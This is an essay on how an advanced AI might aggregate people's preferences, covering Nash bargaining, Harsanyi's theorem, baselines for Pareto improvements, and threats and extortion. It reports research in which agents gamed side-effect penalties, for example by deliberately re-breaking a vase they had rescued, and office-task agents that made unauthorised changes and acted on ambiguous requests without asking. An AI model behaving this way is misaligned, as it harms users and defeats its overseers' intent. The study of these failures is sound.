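The Nash solution depends heavily on what happens if the parties don't agree. In item 13 of *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple says his program should look for a Nash bargain "with respect to the random dictator policy". In a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one person and that person's favourite option wins. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite, since their answer matters only if they win the draw.

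Taken literally, this would let the winner do anything to everyone else. When a reader later raised a worry about fanatics who want others to suffer, Dalrymple explained that the winner would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence.

Let (2, 2) stand for that world. Person 1 would choose A and person 2 would choose B. An even chance of each is worth (11 + 3)/2 = 7 to person 1 and (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 to person 2, so the disagreement point is (7, 6.5). C gives each person 8, which is better for both than the disagreement point. No lottery among A, B and C has a higher Nash product relative to that point, so the proposal selects C.

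Giving everyone the same chance of winning is a simple kind of equality that many people would accept, but it is still a judgment, and the result depends on who is included. Suppose a third person joins with the same preferences and utilities as person 1. The lottery now has a two-thirds chance of A, which makes it worth 8.33 to each of those two and 5.33 to person 2. Not everyone prefers C to the lottery any more, and the Nash bargain becomes a new lottery with about a 39% chance of A and a 61% chance of C. Dalrymple's plan didn't specify who the stakeholders are, so it didn't settle the odds either.

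He has since changed much of the plan around this proposal. In March 2024 he added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the plan, calling the draft largely outdated. That October, ARIA, the British research agency where he was running a programme, issued a call for proposals titled *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The programme was no longer committed to one formula, and the call listed as an open problem which "social choice mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions" could best deal with irreconcilable differences between stakeholders.

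By January 2026 Dalrymple had become much more optimistic about what AI systems could work out for themselves. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue by davidad and Vals, he says that the good "must offer a Pareto improvement". His speculative argument is that minds in separate universes could settle on a common policy by reasoning about one another. Since they can't coerce each other, each would join only if it gained. He strongly rejects utilitarianism and calls optimising for a single measure of the world "essentially, the root of all evil".

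*Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* doesn't return to the Nash bargain, and a rule that everyone who joins must gain still leaves open how the members divide the gains. Dalrymple expects people's values to converge if they reflect for long enough, which could settle the division too. If he is right, a wise enough AI could work out which of A, B and C is best. His opponent, Gabriel Alfour, thinks that neither people nor language models have discovered any such common idea of the good. In that case, the answer would be one more opinion, held by an AI with a great deal of power.

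Dalrymple does not retract the bargain itself in any of these statements. However, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with him on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he no longer believes the world will coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. A bargain among all citizens would need a lot of such coordination.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to make weights unavoidable. It is about *prospects*, which are lotteries over outcomes, and it makes three main assumptions:

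- Each person's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. These require, roughly, that a person can rank any two prospects, that the rankings are transitive and contain no sudden jumps, and that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison never reverses it.
- The preferences of the agent choosing on everyone's behalf satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the agent. If at least one person also finds it strictly better, the agent strictly prefers it.

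It follows that the agent ranks prospects as if it were maximising the expected value of

U(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + … + w_n u_n(x),

where u_i is person i's utility and the weights w_i are fixed and positive. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that the formula is unsuitable when they don't.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent must be indifferent between two prospects if they give every person the same expected utility, so its ranking depends only on the individual utilities. An expected-utility agent also values an even chance of two outcomes at the midpoint of their values, and likewise for other odds. The only functions of the individual utilities that behave this way are weighted sums, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The third assumption makes the weights positive.

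An agent that sets out only to respect unanimous preferences therefore ends up with a fixed exchange rate between people's utilities. In the example, let w be the weight on person 2's utility divided by the weight on person 1's. Choosing among A, B and C, the agent picks A when w is below 0.6, C when w is between 0.6 and 2.5, and B when w is above 2.5. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, describes how to work backwards from any point on the Pareto frontier to the weights that would justify it, which show how much each person counted. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an agent that nearly satisfies the Pareto condition still maximises something close to a weighted sum.

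Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to an AI whose only requirement is to make a Pareto improvement on a single baseline. The theorem concerns an agent that must rank every pair of prospects and prefer the better one whenever everyone agrees which is better. The Pareto requirement only divides options into permitted and forbidden ones. It would even let the AI choose an outcome worth (10, 2.5) when A, worth (11, 3), was available, because both improve on the baseline of (2, 2).

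No fixed set of weights could reproduce the requirement in every case. Harsanyi's agent would prefer the baseline to D only if w were above 180, which means caring about almost nobody but person 2. Even then, it would accept a loss of 0.1 for person 2 in exchange for a large enough gain for person 1.

Avoiding the problem this way leaves the AI unable to rank most pairs of options. The baseline and the four options make ten pairs, and Pareto comparisons rank only three of them, those between the baseline and A, B and C. The share of pairs they can rank falls quickly as the number of people grows. If each of thirty people were equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of everyone else, the chance that they all agreed would be about one in 537 million. Actual preferences overlap far more, since almost everybody would rather be well than ill.

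Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept a partial ranking as the realistic aim for AI. They call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict comparisons that society generally agrees on. To cover more choices, they would replace universal agreement with near-universal agreement. Where people still disagree, this standard doesn't specify what the AI should do, and Korinek and Balwit regard settling such disagreements as a basic task of governance. In the example, the standard requires the AI to leave the baseline but doesn't determine whether it should go to A, B or C.

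### Lotteries, scales and rough weights

The Nash rule does choose, and it avoids a fixed weighted sum by violating one of the expected-utility axioms. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that no social preference satisfying those axioms would always select the Nash solution. Measured from the original baseline, a fair coin toss between A and B has a Nash product of 5 × 4.5 = 22.5, compared with 9 for A and 8 for B, so the rule ranks the toss above both of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility agent can't do this, because it values the toss at the average of the two.

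Yet many people would toss a coin if A and B were the only options. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that society can reasonably prefer to give each person a fair chance. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has a reason, based on fairness, to give up the axiom. But a lottery does nothing for whoever loses it. If the coin selects A, person 2 gets 3, the same as if A had been chosen without a toss.

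Peitler and Schlag keep all the axioms and try to determine the weights that Harsanyi left open. They set the worst option for each person at 0 and the best at 1, then add up the rescaled utilities. Nobody has to judge how strongly one person feels compared with another, but the result depends on which options are used to set the scale. If D is included, C scores 1.09 and B 1.06, so C wins. If D were worth 50 to person 1 instead of 20, C would score 0.88 and B would win with 1.02. The winner changes even though D fails the requirement in both cases and neither person's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

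A second version sets each person's scale by everything that could conceivably happen, including things that are not currently possible. Peitler and Schlag support using such information with an example from Pearce (2021) about five kindergarten children. Four of them can have 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but only if the fifth child dies of a curable illness. A simple count of who benefits favours the extra toys by four to one. Once the scale includes the possibility of any child dying, one more toy is worth almost nothing.

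This is a clear advantage over methods based only on who prefers what. But the rule gives equal weight to the distance between each person's worst and best outcomes, so a person with mild likes and dislikes counts as much as one for whom the worst outcome is agony.

Designers may not need an exact scale. An AI can rank C above A and B given only that w is between 0.6 and 2.5. It can leave C and D unranked, because D has the higher weighted total when w is below about 1.97 and C does when w is above that. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies aggregation when people, and a planner acting for them, can each hold several utility functions and withhold judgment between them. Using a range still requires interpersonal comparisons, but people who would never agree on an exact weight might agree on a range.

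### Leaving the choice to the people affected

A designer could also have the AI find A, B and C and let the two people choose. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* proposes coalitions of humans and AIs that negotiate Pareto-improving agreements. The proposal draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people will find an efficient arrangement if they can bargain easily and trust the resulting agreements. The paper acknowledges that Coase's theorem doesn't guarantee the arrangement will be fair.

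Bargaining can also add options. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* discusses choosing a point on the Pareto frontier and then letting the parties pay one another for small changes. Suppose that person 1 can pay person 2 in something that both value at one unit of utility per unit paid. If they choose D and person 1 pays 7, they end up at 13 and 8.9, which both prefer to C. However, any payment from 0.1 to 18 leaves both at or above the baseline, so they still have to choose among improvements by agreeing on a price. Under the Nash rule, person 1 would pay 9.05, which puts both at 10.95. In a real negotiation, the price might depend on who could wait longer.

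The essay treats money as "the unit of caring", because a person who accepts a payment shows that it is worth at least as much to them as what they give up. This works well enough between people with similar incomes, but the amounts a billionaire and a poor person offer depend largely on how much each can afford.

When the people affected can't all negotiate, an AI could simulate what they would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, then imagine them all negotiating, including people who aren't present. The imagined bargainers are rational and try to maximise mutual benefit. The model is also told to treat their conclusion as the moral answer and ignore any other moral notions it has learned. But A, B and C all benefit both people, and the prompt doesn't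 define which counts as the greatest mutual benefit. A model that answers C has probably relied on an idea of a fair bargain that it learned from human writing, despite the instruction.

Voting makes the choice of rule more explicit. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls AI using social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. It identifies many points at which the public could have a say, from whether to build a system to the choice of its training data and objectives. It also acknowledges that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and says these weights should be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council advised by experts. Such a council would need members and a voting rule before it could set any weights, so somebody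 else would have to choose those first.

Unlike an ordinary vote, a vote among Pareto improvements doesn't let the majority make anyone worse off than the baseline. But the majority can still keep nearly all of the gains. If we add the third person from Dalrymple's lottery, who shares person 1's preferences, A beats both B and C by two votes to one. The two people in the majority each go from 2 to 11, while person 2 goes from 2 to 3, which the Pareto requirement allows.

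## Better off than what: the choice of baseline

In that vote, person 2 ends up with 3, which counts as an improvement only because the example sets the baseline at 2. If the baseline were 4, the same result would be a loss and the AI would have to reject it. The designers of a real AI would have to define the baseline rather than just pick a number, and at least four definitions have some merit.

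### Four ways to measure one change

Mina is a translator whose utility today is 10. Other companies' software is about to take most of her work, so without the AI she would fall to 4. A former employer cheated her out of a pension, and if she had everything she is owed she would be at 15. The AI has a plan that would leave her at 7. Whether that makes her better off depends on which of these baselines the designers choose:

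- The *starting-state baseline* is the world on the day the operators switch the AI on.
- The *no-AI baseline* is the course the world would have taken if nobody had ever switched it on. This baseline moves, so judging how Mina is doing in 2040 requires an estimate of how she would have been doing in 2040 anyway.
- The *stepwise baseline* is what would happen if the AI did nothing from now on, given everything it has already done. The comparison starts afresh before each action.
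- The *entitlement baseline* is what each person has a right to, whatever they now hold.

The stepwise baseline's answer depends on how the plan is divided into steps. Suppose the first half of the plan finds Mina new clients, so she would end up at 9 if the AI stopped there. The second half passes some of those clients to other translators and brings her down to 7.

| Baseline | Mina at the baseline | Mina after the AI acts | Change |
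|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| No AI | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Entitlement | 15 | 7 | −8 |
| Stepwise, first half of the plan | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Stepwise, second half of the plan | 9 | 7 | −2 |

With the stepwise baseline, the AI could begin the plan but not finish it. If it did both halves in a single action, the change would be a gain of 3 and the plan would pass.

Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the plan harms Mina, because they use different baselines. The no-AI baseline is closest to how courts usually assess damages, by asking how the victim would have fared otherwise. But Mina may well compare her life under the plan with her life now, and her lawyer would use the pension as a point of comparison.

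### What research on side effects found

AI researchers ran into the same choice in a much humbler setting. A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, unless the reward mentions vases. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so researchers tried penalising change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave a simulated agent

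task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets how much that matters. They then tried three baselines in tiny grid worlds.

One of these worlds is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so an agent with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt. This happened with two of the three measures of change tested. This is called *interference*, because the agent stops something that has nothing to do with its task.

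In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the inaction baseline. With several of the penalties, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline prevented both kinds of behaviour in these tests.

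Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described a case where the stepwise baseline fails. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline of doing nothing includes a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They recommended comparing with inaction from the beginning after all, and left how to choose a baseline to later work.

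Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash and spill any coffee inside, so the stepwise baseline would not penalize the AI for spilling it, as Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) concluded that the field needed a new baseline, one that discourages an agent from undoing its task but lets it close a door it has opened. They added that no baseline removes the need to decide which changes are bad. For example, if a chemical plant's AI is penalized for each kilogram of waste, it will release a little poison rather than a lot of oxygen.

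These experiments measured changes to a room, whereas a Pareto requirement concerns people's gains and losses. The interference problem is almost unchanged. An AI that had to keep everyone at least as well off as they are today would have to stop a café from losing its customers to a better one across the road. The offsetting problem is weaker, because the AI has no incentive to undo its good work, but the no-AI baseline would still allow it to. If the AI cured a dying patient in March, it could kill her in June, because without the AI she would have been dead by then. The stepwise baseline forbids killing her but still allows the AI to stop supplying a drug she needs every month, because stopping counts as doing nothing.

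*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating models, rather than penalising them during training. One such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which the model completed the task. When a request was ambiguous, for example because two emails had the same subject, the models went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time.

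Newer models may do better or worse, but the change in the baseline is more lasting. The baseline is now closer to what the user is entitled to than to a forecast. A change to the calendar is judged by what the user permitted, regardless of what would have happened to the calendar anyway. This works because somebody wrote out the permissions for every task, whereas no one has such a list for the whole world. Even for these tasks, the benchmark presents its list as an auditable default rather than a universally correct boundary.

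### When the forecast is terrible

A no-AI baseline guarantees people only that they will be no worse off than they would have been without the AI. Everyone alive today will age and die unless medicine changes drastically. If a company's AI could stop ageing, the company could offer everyone a thousand healthy years and a modest allowance in return for all political power and everything else of value. Most people would probably rather live on those terms than die at 85. For them the offer would be an improvement over the baseline, and so would almost any other plan that included the cure.

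Using the starting state as the baseline instead causes the opposite problem. A healthy thirty-year-old will normally be in worse shape at eighty. If the AI can't stop ageing, every available outcome, including the one where the AI does nothing, leaves somebody worse off than today, so a strict rule would forbid them all.

A defender of the no-AI baseline can say that the thousand years are a real benefit, and that refusing them because the company gets too much would kill people for the sake of a principle. That is a good reason to accept the offer if no other offer is available. But an AI that can stop ageing could presumably do so without giving its owner the world, and the Pareto requirement permits either outcome.

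The problem is worse if the forecast includes another AI. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, defined "non-obstruction" as a test of whether switching on an AI leaves people less able to pursue their goals. Turner acknowledges that if an unfriendly AI is going to kill everyone soon, an AI that kills everyone first passes the test. A brutal regime would pass more easily. If death is worth 0 and an ordinary life today is worth 10, a regime that holds everybody at 1 is a Pareto improvement on extinction.

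It may be right to prefer the regime to extinction. But the forecast would most likely come from developers who want to switch on their own AI, and the grimmer the forecast, the more the rule lets them do. They might even have a reason to make the danger worse.

The baseline Dalrymple chose for his lottery, a world without superintelligence, excludes both the AI being judged and its rival. People in that world would live roughly as they do now, so the brutal regime fails the test. They would still age, though, so the company with the cure could still make its offer. A second drawback is that a world without superintelligence may not be achievable. If a rival is coming and the only way to stop it is to close a chip factory at its owner's expense, the owner ends up below the baseline, so the AI would have to let the rival proceed.

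### Slavery and "where we are"

With the starting-state baseline, freeing slaves is not a Pareto improvement, because slaveholders lose. The AI could free slaves only if it also compensated the slaveholders. Britain did something like this in 1833, when Parliament set aside £20 million for slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. If the baseline is what people are entitled to, slaveholders lose nothing that was rightfully theirs, and they owe compensation to the people they enslaved. With a no-AI baseline, the answer depends on a prediction of what would have happened without the AI. Slaveholders would need compensation if their position was secure, but not if they were about to lose everything in a revolt.

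Economists who used the status quo as a baseline had reasons that had little to do with admiring it. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and require near-unanimity to approve them. If a bridge is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the cost must leave everyone better off. If nobody can find one, the bridge may not be worth building. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation*, Wicksell described this method as a way to achieve as much justice as can be attained. He did not believe the method made the existing distribution of property just. He thought fair taxation presupposes a fair distribution of property, and that a society may correct indefensible privileges without the consent of the privileged.

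James Buchanan, an American economist who built a theory of constitutions on Wicksell's idea, was stricter. In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) wrote that "we start from here, from where we are", and not from an idealised world with a different history. Nobody will hand down rules for living together "from on high", so people have to find them by agreement. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), a reformer in Buchanan's scheme offers each change as a hypothesis, which fails if the others don't agree to it. The reformer must also be ready to pay compensation wherever agreement requires it.

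Buchanan's best defence of starting from the status quo is that anyone who chose a different baseline would be imposing their view of justice on people who reject it. According to an article from AIER, an American economics institute, he didn't value the status quo for its own sake, but he treated people's acceptance of it as evidence. The article concedes that this will not persuade many readers where obvious injustice persists. If slaves would be whipped for objecting, their silence is very little evidence that they accept their situation.

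Buchanan's status quo could also shift. Econlib's *Lessons and Challenges in The Limits of Liberty* describes his idea of "renegotiation expectations", meaning what each person could get if society fell back into anarchy and everyone bargained again. If slaves became strong enough to fight, their expectations would rise and the existing arrangement would no longer be stable. But people who stay weak can expect little. Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019) notes that he thought it conceivable that people would give up their "personhood" in return for spending less effort on attack and defence.

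John Rawls had already objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice. His example came from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who had used bargaining theory to divide the evenings between two neighbouring musicians. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Luke would rather have silence than have both play at once, but Matthew would rather both play. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gave him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Rawls thought this was plainly wrong, and that the calculation lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

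Buchanan's defenders reply that he opposed slavery. Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Slavery* (2017) argues that he made a stronger ethical case against it in a 1991 article than most of his rivals could. *Exchanges with and without the sword* argues that his theory could have included a right of exit, which would distinguish free exchange from exchange under threat. Such a right would condemn slavery, but it would also add an entitlement to the baseline, because everyone would hold it before the bargaining starts, whether or not their society recognizes it.

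The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest alone gives people a reason to reject a coercive starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he imagines masters who notice how much they spend on guards and whips. They offer to free their slaves and share the savings with them if the slaves keep serving voluntarily. Compared with slavery, everyone gains, and the slaves agree. Once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving and they stop, as tends to happen with bargains that rest on coercion.

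Gauthier's own starting point is a version of a condition in John Locke's theory of property. Roughly, people may not improve their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been without them. A slave would do better if the master weren't there, so the master can't count the slave's labour among his initial holdings. A passer-by who ignores a drowning swimmer doesn't violate the condition, since the swimmer would also have drowned if the passer-by hadn't been there.

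Gauthier's condition deals with slavery without appealing to a full theory of a just society. It helps less with the brutal regime, because the subjects would be dead without the regime. Gauthier could answer that his condition sets only the starting point for bargaining. He had a separate principle for dividing the gains, close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and a regime that kept nearly all the gains would violate it. Designers who gave this answer would be relying on the division rule to exclude the regime, which they had wanted the baseline to do. Gauthier's argument from stability also depends on the weaker side being able to walk away, and a powerful enough AI could hold the former slaves to their bargain indefinitely.

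### Land, galaxies and future income

Much of what an advanced AI could distribute has no owner today. Locke held that people may take unowned land by working it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), interpreted this as a rule against making others worse off than they would be if the land had stayed unowned. The rule stops someone from taking the only water hole in a desert and charging what he likes. Nozick expected it to stop very little else, because private property makes a society so much more productive that people without land usually do better than they would if nobody owned any.

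The policy writer Matt Bruenig calls this a sleight of hand. In *Pareto Fail*, he points out that anyone could walk across a field before somebody fenced it, so everyone else loses something when the fence goes up. To show that they gain in the end, Nozick has to compare a whole system of private property with having no system at all. Social democracy would pass that test too, as would almost any set of institutions.

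Nozick could answer that he needed to show only that someone who fences off unclaimed land wrongs nobody, not that private property is better than every alternative. People who would have preferred social democracy are not wronged, on this view, because they had no prior right to it. This answer assumes that unclaimed land belongs to no one. If it belongs to everyone jointly, the person who fences it off needs permission.

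No one is using other galaxies now. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty in space, but it has no rule for dividing a galaxy. Suppose two people each hold 1, and an AI can reach new resources worth 100. If the baseline is what they hold now, the AI could give all 100 to one person, since the other loses nothing. If the baseline also includes a right to half the new resources, the only division that leaves neither person below it is 50 each. The Pareto requirement excludes no division in the first case, and in the second the theory of entitlement already determines the division. If much of Drexler's thousandfold growth came from resources like these, the requirement would do little to determine who got it.

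Bruenig applies the same reasoning to income. Writing before 2016, he pointed out that nobody had yet received the income of 2016, so a government that distributed it differently would take nothing from anyone. People's expectations of that income are a weak basis for objecting, because they probably add up to several times the income there will be and are constantly disappointed under capitalism. He gives the example of a forklift driver who expects to keep a union job until retirement but loses the union when another company buys the firm.

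Bruenig is arguing against defenders of laissez-faire, and he may dismiss expectations too quickly, since people take out mortgages and have children because of them. Still, the difficulty applies to Mina, whose 10 includes years of translation work she hasn't yet done. If the starting state covers only what she already has, such as her savings, she could lose her career without falling below it. If it also covers what she expects, designers need to decide which expectations are reasonable, and the AI may not be able to meet everyone's baselines at once.

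### Status quo bias

Every baseline tied to present holdings favours whoever has them. *Or is economics inherently right wing?*, a post on the economics blog Mainly Macro, gives the example of government debt. Reducing it makes today's taxpayers worse off because they have to pay for it. A government limited to Pareto improvements could therefore never reduce the debt, even if that left people not yet born to pay it instead.

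In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) collect evidence that people favour the status quo even when they have no good reason to. In one study, two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a very reliable supply and one with a less reliable supply, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep the service they had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

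The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks raising some quantity would be bad, we can ask whether they think lowering it would be good. A person who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is better than any nearby level. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence, which many people oppose raising but would hardly want to lower.

A Pareto requirement measured from the starting state rules out changes in both directions almost by design. If the richest tenth of a country own 60% of its land, cutting their share to 50% hurts them and raising it to 70% hurts somebody else. If they had started with 50%, the rule would protect that share just as firmly. A commenter on *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, an online post about how an AI should treat human preferences, raised this worry and mentioned Drexler's proposal. The post's author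 replied that only people's present values should be fixed in advance, and that an AI could then make changes that left some people worse off.

But the requirement's supporters needn't claim that 60% is the best figure. Bostrom and Ord's test concerns a change's overall consequences, while the requirement concerns who may impose a loss on whom. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the burdens of a transition can justify leaving things alone, and losing property can impose such burdens because people arrange their lives around what they own.

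They have a second test for that defence. In it, a poison in the water supply is going to make everyone less intelligent, and a safe gene therapy would exactly cancel the effect. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become cleverer than people are now unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent that, so neither the higher level of intelligence nor the transition to it can be so bad.

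The same test applies to land. Suppose a river is slowly changing course and will move some fields from a large estate to its poorer neighbours. If nobody thinks the government must build a dam to prevent this, a more equal distribution can't be so terrible, even counting the disruption. The landowner can still reply that losing land to a river is different from having an AI take it. The test has little force for people who think that difference matters a great deal, but it works better against those who defend the status quo because of its results.

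### A baseline as a truce

Using any of these baselines seems to mean either endorsing existing holdings or relying on a theory of what people have a right to. The starting state protects what people have now, the no-AI baseline protects what their present advantages would have brought them, and Buchanan's renegotiation protects what they could win in a fight. The other baselines rely on claims about rights. Mina's pension, a right of exit, a ban on profiting from coercion and equal shares in the galaxies are all claims of this kind, and people who disagree about justice disagree about them too. Choosing a date or a forecast just for convenience doesn't avoid the problem, because some people gain by the choice and others lose.

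People can accept a baseline without endorsing it. In 1953, the armies fighting in Korea stopped near the line where they stood. Neither Korean government gave up its claim to the whole peninsula, and no peace treaty followed, but the line has held for more than seventy years. Rival countries could likewise agree that no AI will push anyone below their present position, even if each still believes that the others have too much. Each side would only need to prefer the agreement to a conflict, which is far easier than agreeing on a theory of property.

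It is easier partly because a truce needs the consent only of those who could otherwise fight, which would have excluded slaves. A truce also normally leaves disputes open, so that either side can pursue its claims later by other means. An AI that enforced a starting-state baseline would prevent this, because correcting an old injustice makes its beneficiaries worse off. Mina's employer, for example, would keep the pension money forever.

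The parties could prevent this by writing exceptions into the truce at the start. They could set an expiry date for the baseline, or have the AI treat a court's judgment as part of the baseline, so that Mina could still sue. They could also leave the galaxies undivided until people have agreed on how to share them. These terms are much easier to negotiate early, since anyone who benefits from the baseline will later have a reason to refuse.

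## Threats, vetoes and bargaining

People negotiating such terms would know that the AI acts only when nobody loses, and they could exploit this. One party might threaten to make things worse if there is no deal, so that even a bad deal counts as an improvement. Another might refuse a good deal until everyone else offers more.

### How a threat changes the division

Suppose that Ana and Ben can divide 10 units of money, each worth one unit of utility to either of them, and that each gets 0 if they don't agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 5 each. Now suppose that before the talks start, Ana commits to sabotage that would leave her with −1 and Ben with −4 if the talks fail. This moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−1, −4). The Nash solution now maximises (x_A + 1)(x_B + 4), where x_A and x_B are their shares and add up to 10, so Ana gets 6.5 and Ben gets 3.5.

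| Commitment before the talks | If the talks fail (Ana, Ben) | Nash solution (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Ana's sabotage would cost her 1 and Ben 4 | −1, −4 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| Ana's sabotage would cost her 1 and Ben 12 | −1, −12 | 10.5, −0.5 |
| Each threatens to lose 1 in order to cost the other 4 | −5, −5 | 5, 5 |

Ana's share rises by half the difference between what the sabotage would cost Ben and what it would cost her. She therefore gains from any credible threat that would hurt him more than her, and if he gives in, she never has to carry it out. In the third row, Ben gives her the whole 10 plus 0.5 of his own, which leaves him worse off than if they had never met. He still prefers this to the −12 he would get if she carried out the threat. An AI that took the threatened outcome as its baseline would therefore count the deal as a Pareto improvement and could help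 to arrange it.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then divide the gains over that outcome. Ben can therefore protect himself with a threat of his own, as in the last row. The division returns to 5 each, but each would now lose 5 if the talks failed, whereas before neither would have lost anything.

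### Trade and extortion

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the main difference between extortion and trade is the default point, meaning what would happen without the offer or the threat. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, he says that a victim who gives in to extortion ends up worse off than in the default, and that carrying out the threat would leave both sides worse off than in the default. A customer who haggles is also, in a sense, threatening to walk away, but walking away only returns the shopkeeper to the default.

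Whether Ana's smaller threat counts as extortion depends on the default. If the default is no deal, Ben gains by giving in, since he gets 3.5 instead of 0, and Ana is merely a ruthless negotiator. But he loses 1.5 if the default is the equal split they would otherwise have agreed on, and that makes her an extorter. Her larger threat is extortion under either default.

Real disputes are often about what the default is. Armstrong writes that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. His definition of extortion also leaves out fairness, so many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some defaults.

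Another test is whether the target would do better if everyone knew that the target never gives in. Ben would, because Ana would have no reason to commit to sabotage that could only cost her money, and the split would stay at 5 each. A shopkeeper known to reject every offer would go out of business. The test gives a sensible answer in both cases, but it works less well for an example from *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, in which a passer-by will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. If the passer-by would really walk away without the money, a parent does better by paying, so the test classifies this as trade. Many people would call it extortion, because the default they use is what the passer-by ought to do, which is to save the child anyway.

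In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong later argued that extortion and brinksmanship affect an audience differently. He imagines an extorter who threatens twenty shopkeepers. If one refuses to pay, burning down that shop persuades the other nineteen to pay. But a trader who uses brinksmanship, wrecking deals to get better terms, only scares off future partners. The incentives change when there is one target and many possible extorters. Each payment then encourages the next threat, so the target has good reason to refuse even if refusing leads to serious harm.

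An AI that arranged deals for a whole population would be that kind of target. Its designers could have it measure gains against what would have happened if nobody had expected threats to work, which would take Ana's sabotage out of the baseline. The AI would then have to distinguish an army raised to frighten a neighbour from one raised for defence, and governments would claim defence in both cases. An extorter who wanted to impress others might also carry out the threat anyway, leaving Ben at −12 because the AI refused a deal that would have left him at −0.5.

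### Hold-outs and false claims

A rule that nobody may lose can also give everybody a veto. Suppose a town would gain 100 from a flood barrier that needs strips of land from twenty owners, each of whom would lose 1. Paying each owner 2 would leave the town with 60. But the town can't build without every strip, so each owner can hold out for more. If all of them ask for 6, the bill comes to 120 and nobody gets a barrier. Wicksell asked only for near-unanimity on public spending, which makes a single hold-out much less powerful. (Some owners might refuse any price for reasons that have nothing to do with bargaining.)

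Owners can also exaggerate what they would lose. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows how much harm this can do under the Nash solution. In the earlier example, two people start at 2 each and an AI can bring about A, worth (11, 3), B, worth (3, 10), or C, worth (8, 8). If person 1 knows the other's preferences, she can claim that B and C would both be terrible for her. A is then the only improvement left, so the AI picks it, and she gets 11 instead of 8. If person 2 also lies, about A and C, no option is left that both claim to want, and they stay at 2.

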